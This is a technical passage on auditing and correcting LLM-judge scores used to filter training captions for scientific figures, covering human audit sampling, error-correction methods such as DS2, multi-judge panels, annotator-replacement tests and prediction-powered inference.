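Self-preference could also have influenced MLBCAP's final step, in which GPT-4o usually chose its own caption, although the vision experts' preference for MLBCAP suggests that this was often the right choice. Testing for self-preference would require other judges to choose from the same four captions. SciFigBench offers slight evidence against a preference for the whole model family, because GPT-4o underrated GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, more than it underrated the other three models. However, GPT-5.2 also wrote the best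 descriptions, so its scores had the most room to fall.

### Whose idea of a helpful caption?

Whether any of these tendencies is an error depends on which readers the filter should serve. Lyu and Thompson explicitly chose workers with experience in an occupation as the raters whose standards the judge should match, without assuming that the workers were objectively right. The caption judges had no such target. They were prompted to rate how well a caption could help "readers", without being told whether those readers were specialists, students or people from another field.

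The prompt for Hsu and colleagues' question-based method describes the readers as mostly researchers in the paper's field and AI. That method did worse than direct scoring, but the two differ in too many other ways to tell whether describing the readers helped.

When no reader is specified, the scores reflect the judge's own biases. A judge that scores captions on completeness suits a reader who wants every line and axis named, but it may reject the short caption a specialist would prefer. A judge that reads only the paper's text may suit readers who want a summary of the discussion, but it can't properly credit visual details that the text leaves out. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect accessibility, since a blind reader may need those details. The judges in the two 2025 filters also received the image, which should help, though neither study tested the scores with blind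 readers.

A filter could select considerably different training captions depending on which readers' standards it matches, and a generator trained on those captions would learn to write for those readers. The SciCap-Eval undergraduates' ratings depended more on the takeaway than the doctoral students' did, so a filter that matched the undergraduates' standards would probably reject the tagger chart caption "Accuracy of the two taggers against number of training sentences". A filter that matched the doctoral students' standards might keep it because it names what the chart plots.

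## How can the labels be checked and corrected before use?

Researchers can find the systematic errors that a distilled scorer shares with its judge by having qualified people rate a sample of the captions to be filtered.

### A human audit, step by step

The sample should come from the collection itself. SciCap-Eval is a poor substitute because most of its captions are machine-written. Taking one caption per paper also helps, since captions by the same authors tend to resemble each other.

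A simple random sample would contain few captions scored just below the threshold. If the distilled scorer's scores were distributed like GPT-4o's scores for the 3,000 MLBCAP captions, a random sample of 400 would include about 22 with a score of 4. Researchers could instead draw 100 captions scored 1 to 3, 100 scored 4, 100 scored 5 and 100 scored 6. These should be the distilled scorer's scores, because they determine which captions are kept.

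At least two people who know the field then rate each caption while looking at the figure and the paragraphs that mention it. They need to know which readers the captions should serve, and they shouldn't see each other's scores or the model's. They should score each caption from 1 to 6 and say whether they would keep it. Two ratings of each of 400 captions would take 40 to 80 hours and cost $800 to $1,600 if each rating took as long as the doctoral students in the SciCap-Eval study spent on a figure, at the same hourly pay.

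The researchers also run the original judge on the same captions. If people agree with the judge but not with the distilled scorer, distillation introduced the error, and scoring the collection with the judge may fix it. If both models differ from people in the same way, the researchers need a different prompt or judge.

Suppose the raters would keep 10 of the 100 captions scored 1 to 3, 40 of those scored 4, 70 of those scored 5 and 90 of those scored 6. With a threshold of 5, they accept 160 of the 200 captions that pass, or 80%. But the collection has more 5s than 6s, so the researchers must weight each group by its real size, which lowers the figure to 77%. With GPT-4o's distribution, the possible thresholds compare as follows:

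| Threshold | Share of collection kept | Kept captions that people accept | Rejected captions that people would keep | Good captions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 75% | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 76% | 77% | 17% | 7% |
| 6 | 27% | 90% | 52% | 61% |

Researchers can use a table like this to correct for leniency by choosing a threshold that suits human standards. In this example, a threshold of 6 gives the cleanest training set but discards most of the good captions. The chosen threshold may look best partly by luck, so they should check its acceptance rate on new captions.

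### How many captions are enough?

An interval for a correlation comes from converting r to a scale on which its sampling error is nearly constant:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.5 on 200 captions, z is 0.549 with a 95% margin of 0.140, which converts back to a correlation between 0.39 and 0.60. An audit of this size can show that a scorer agrees with human judges more than chance would, but it can't reliably separate a scorer with a correlation of 0.45 from one with 0.55.

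The 95% margin of error for an acceptance rate p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of captions checked. If people accept 80% of 200 kept captions, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points. Reducing it to three points would take about 680 captions. Having two people rate each of the 200 captions makes the ratings more reliable, but n is still 200.

Detecting rare errors requires larger samples. If raters find no false numbers in 200 kept captions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. In a training set the size of MLBCAP's, that would be about 2,000 captions with false numbers.

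### Three recent validations

Some recent papers have checked their filters against human judgments, though on small samples. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) had a judge score machine-written problems about networks from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including clarity and whether the answer was unique, and removed any problem that scored below 3 on any quality. In *MINOS*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) filtered GPT-4o's evaluations of image-related tasks to train a smaller scorer. In *SciToT*, Fris, Tao and colleagues (2026) generated search queries that imitate a researcher's vague memory of a paper, and had a judge score each query's match to its paper from 0 to 2.

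| | Items checked | Agreement between people | Agreement of judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph problems | 20 | 0.903 (quadratic weighted kappa) | 0.887 and 0.880 |
| MINOS | 50 | Not reported | "63.9", statistic not named |
| SciToT | 100 | 0.210 (linear weighted kappa) | 0.421 and 0.302 |

The graph study's results look the strongest, but they come from two raters and 20 problems. Pooling the four qualities may also have raised the coefficients, since raters can agree that clarity scores are generally higher than naturalness scores without agreeing on which problems are better. The filter removed 63 of 265 problems, so a random 20 from the full set would include only about five rejected ones, too few to estimate how often the filter rejects good problems.

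The MINOS figure is probably a correlation of 0.639, because the paper multiplies correlations by 100 elsewhere and a percentage of 50 items would be an even whole number. If so, its 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.78. All 50 items came from data that had passed the filter, so they provide no evidence about what the filter wrongly removed.

An audit should report agreement separately for each score. In the MINOS paper, the finished scorer matched people's score for 57.9% of the responses they gave a 3, but for only 4.4% of those they gave a 5. A filter that kept only the scorer's 5s would lose nearly all the responses people rated 5.

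In SciToT, the judge's average kappa of 0.36 was higher than the agreement between the two people. Both comparisons are hard to interpret because nearly all the scores were the same: the top score made up 92.5% of the people's ratings, and the judge gave it to 97 of the 100 queries. The filter removed only queries that scored 0, which were two of 11,501, and neither the judge nor the people gave a 0 to any query in the sample. The kappas therefore measure agreement on whether a query scored 1 or 2, which didn't affect the filter. Fris and colleagues checked both removed queries by hand and describe the scores as a filter, not a fine-grained measure of quality.

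### Correcting scores without human labels

In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) present DS2, a method that estimates and corrects a judge's errors without human ratings. They tested it on about 300,000 pairs of requests and responses that three models had scored from 0 to 5.

DS2 describes a judge's errors with a score transition matrix, a table with a row for each true score and a column for each score the judge might give:

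T(i, j) = probability that the judge gives score j when the true score is i

A perfect judge's matrix would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. The true scores are unknown, so DS2 estimates the matrix from similar texts. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. DS2 assumes that a text has the same true score as its two nearest neighbours, so any differences among their three scores come from the judge's errors. It also assumes that the error rates depend only on the true score and that the judge's errors on neighbouring texts are independent.

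A version with only two scores, "keep" and "drop", is enough to see how this works. Suppose the judge marks 62% of captions "keep". In 50.2% of cases, both a caption and its nearest neighbour get a "keep", and in 44.06% the caption and both neighbours do. Let g be the share of good captions, a the probability that the judge keeps a good one, and b the probability that it keeps a bad one:

ga + (1 − g)b = 0.62

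ga² + (1 − g)b² = 0.502

ga³ + (1 − g)b³ = 0.4406

If the judge is better than chance, the only solution is a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and g = 0.6, so it drops 10% of good captions and keeps 20% of bad ones. The full method solves the same kind of problem with six scores.

The matrix gives the number of errors but doesn't show which captions they affect. In the example, the judge keeps 620 of 1,000 captions, of which 540 are good and 80 are bad. DS2 ranks the 620 by how well each caption's score agrees with its neighbours' scores. It treats the 80 with the lowest agreement as errors and gives them the score their neighbours support. Pang and colleagues limit the number of changes, because otherwise the method lowers too many rare high scores to the most common score, usually 3.

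They then selected 10,000 examples with the raw or corrected scores, favouring unusual examples among those with equal scores. The table shows the average results on five benchmarks for two models trained on these selections:

| Judge | Llama-3.1-8B, raw | Llama-3.1-8B, corrected | Mistral-7B, raw | Mistral-7B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.2 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 60.2 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
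| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 61.1 | 51.4 | 51.4 |

Random selection gave 57.4 for the Llama model and 49.3 for the Mistral model, so most of the benefit came from selecting by score, even when the scores were raw. Pang and colleagues also tried the corrected scores with two other selection methods. Across all 18 comparisons, correction raised the average result in 15, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one, with a mean gain of about 0.7 points. Any single gain could be due to chance, since one of the benchmarks used only 200 questions. The overall pattern is more convincing, although the comparisons aren't independent because they share much of the same data.

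These results don't show that the corrected scores are closer to the scores people give. After correction, more texts had scores within an average of one point of their neighbours' scores. For the Llama judge, the share rose from 58.3% to 78.8%. But the correction moves scores towards those of their neighbours, so the share would rise even if the neighbours' scores were wrong.

### Where the neighbour assumption fails

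Suppose one caption says that two taggers perform alike above 20,000 training sentences, and another is identical except that it wrongly says 50,000. An embedding model would place them very close together. If the judge notices the error and gives the false caption a 1, but its neighbours have 5s, DS2 may "correct" the 1 to a 5.

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that changing a single word can reverse a text's meaning. They argue that the method tolerates some violations because it averages over the whole dataset, and that their judges scored rarity, complexity and informativeness as well as correctness. But averaging reduces errors in the matrix more than errors in an individual caption's new score, which comes from that caption's own neighbours. Neighbours can also differ in quality when none contains a factual error. In one of their examples, GPT-4o-mini scored three nearest-neighbour texts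 about the colour of Mars 2, 5 and 1.

DS2 also can't detect errors that the judge makes consistently. The lenient judge in the ten-caption example scores every caption one point too high, so captions with the same true score always get the same score, and DS2 would find nothing to correct. If a judge overrates formal but empty captions, and those captions are neighbours, their high scores will appear correct because they match.

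The pull towards common scores could be a particular problem for captions, because a bad caption's neighbours would often have 5s from GPT-4o. The correction could then raise the bad caption's score and return it to the training set. A human audit would have to compare both the raw and the corrected scores with human scores before anyone relied on the correction.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, used DS2 to separate examples scored 0 to 2 from those scored 3 to 5, and note that nobody has independently verified these scores. They had GPT-4o-mini combine and rewrite 123,786 of the low-scoring examples into 54,888 new ones instead of discarding the group. Models trained on the new examples did better on average than those trained on the original low-scoring group or on all 300,000 examples. A manual check still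 found answers that weren't faithful to their sources. Rewriting captions could repair vague text, but it could also add invented details.

### Adding more judges

Averaging several judges reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. The effective number of independent judges is:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors persisted across different model families, prompts and training seeds.

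Pooling judges' scores can give worse results than using one judge. Pang and colleagues combined examples that their three judges had rated 5, then added examples that all three had rated 4. Llama trained on this selection averaged 58.2 and Mistral 48.9, both lower than when trained using any single judge's raw scores. Pang and colleagues don't specify whether the pooled selection also favoured unusual examples, which may explain part of the difference.

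Having one model score the same item repeatedly addresses only the inconsistency of its scores. For MINOS, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each item ten times. If an item also had a human score, they kept it only if at least one of GPT-4o's scores matched. Otherwise, they used the most common of the ten scores. This step raised the trained scorer's average correlation with human judgments from 0.371 to 0.390, but much of the gain may come from the human scores used in filtering rather than from the repetition.

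Human raters can still use a panel in an audit by checking the captions on which the judges disagree. They should also check some unanimous decisions, because the judges may all have made the same mistake.

### Removing only the lowest scores

Because GPT-4 and human raters both seemed more reliable about bad captions than good ones, a cautious filter can remove only the lowest-scoring captions. With GPT-4o's score distribution, a threshold of 3 would remove 15.4% of the captions, compared with 24.3% at a threshold of 5.

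A low threshold would also make the selection less sensitive to small errors. With the same distribution, a one-point error could change the decision for 54% of captions at a threshold of 5, compared with 13.6% at 3 and 8.9% at 4.

A filter like this keeps most of the mediocre captions and any false ones with high scores. No one has tested whether it produces a better caption generator than a stricter filter.

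### Checking accuracy separately

A single score for helpfulness can hide a factual error, so a filter needs a separate check for accuracy. For the tagger caption, the check would list each claim, such as which tagger is better and where the curves meet, and compare it with the chart and the paragraphs. If any claim contradicted them, the filter would remove the caption, however high its overall score. A person should judge any claim that the chart and paragraphs neither support nor contradict.

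The graph study used a similar process for programs that calculate the correct answers. A model wrote the programs, and people created test cases that revealed errors in about 20% of them. Wang and colleagues then had the model revise the faulty programs until they passed. Captions rarely have such a decisive test, although the data behind a chart could provide one where authors have published it.

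Researchers can also test a scorer by damaging captions on purpose. In the MINOS study, Zhang and colleagues replaced a quarter of the text segments in each response at random, yet their scorer gave a lower score to only 71.27% of the damaged versions. To audit a caption scorer, researchers could change one number or swap the names of two methods, then measure how often the score falls below the threshold. They would not need human ratings, because they would know which version is false.

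### Can a judge replace a human rater?

An audit still needs a standard for how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with individual human raters. The test needs at least three people who have all rated the same set of roughly 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person's scores and the judge's with the remaining people's scores. Suppose three students give a caption a 3, a 5 and a 5, and the judge gives it a 5. With the first student left out, the judge is closer to the other two. With either of the others left out, the judge and that student tie. A statistical test over all the items then determines whether the judge does at least nearly as well as the person left out. The margin allowed reflects the cost of human ratings and is larger when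 the raters are experts. The judge passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, and none passed when the prompt contained no examples. With four rated examples, two passed on smaller samples. When the researchers tested each quality separately, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency (faithfulness to the source). Imbalanced scores may have contributed to the failures, but the result is another reason to check captions' accuracy separately.

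SciCap-Eval can't support this test because only one doctoral student ranked most of its figures. A newer version, by Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, doesn't require the same people to rate every item, but it still needs at least three human ratings for each. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one rating per item with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if alpha doesn't fall by more than a set margin:

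margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

If the human raters' alpha is 0.50, the margin is 0.05, so the judge passes only if alpha stays above 0.45 with 95% confidence. In simulations with 100 items, the test passed 88% of judges that were more accurate than the raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 35% of judge-dataset pairs with the default prompt, and in 47% when each judge used its best prompt. No judge passed on Flickr8k-Expert, which contains expert ratings of photo captions. The experts' alpha was 0.87, and the closest judge lowered it to 0.85, a slightly larger drop than the margin allows.

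A judge that answers at random can pass the test when people barely agree with each other, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where people's alpha is at least 0.2. Judging by their kappas, the vision experts in the MLBCAP study would probably fall below this minimum on which caption was best, but not on which was worst. Even a judge that passes may not suit a particular filter, because the test doesn't examine the filter's threshold.

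### Combining a few human ratings with many scores

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human ratings to correct an average calculated from a model's scores. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), one of its recent applications, cites a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos and colleagues as the original source. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula for judges:

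corrected average = judge's average on all items − average of (judge − human) on the rated items

Suppose a scorer would keep 76% of the captions in a collection. In a random audit of 200 captions, it would keep 156 (78%) and people would keep 114 (57%), a gap of 21 points. Subtracting that gap from 76% gives a corrected estimate that people would keep about 55% of the collection. This is lower than the 57% from the human ratings alone because the audit contained a slightly higher share of captions that the scorer would keep than the collection does.

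The correction removes the scorer's average bias, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. If, among the 200 captions, the scorer would keep 50 that people would reject and people would keep eight that the scorer would reject, the 95% margin of error is about 6.9 points, the same as with the human ratings alone. A refinement called PPI++ gives the scorer's ratings less weight when they are less informative. In this example the best weight is about a half, which gives an estimate of 56% with a margin of 6.2 points.

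*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference is sometimes worse than using the human ratings alone when there are very few of them, and the paper's software requires at least 15 rated items. The formula also assumes that the audited captions were chosen at random, so researchers who oversample captions near the threshold have to weight them to correct for the oversampling.

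When scores are available for a very large collection and have a correlation of r with the human ratings, the best weight makes n human ratings as informative as n/(1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.5, 200 ratings are as informative as about 267. Among the captions that pass the filter, where the correlation might be only about 0.19, they would be as informative as about 207. The method doesn't change individual labels. It can estimate how many of the kept captions people would reject, but it can't identify which ones to remove.
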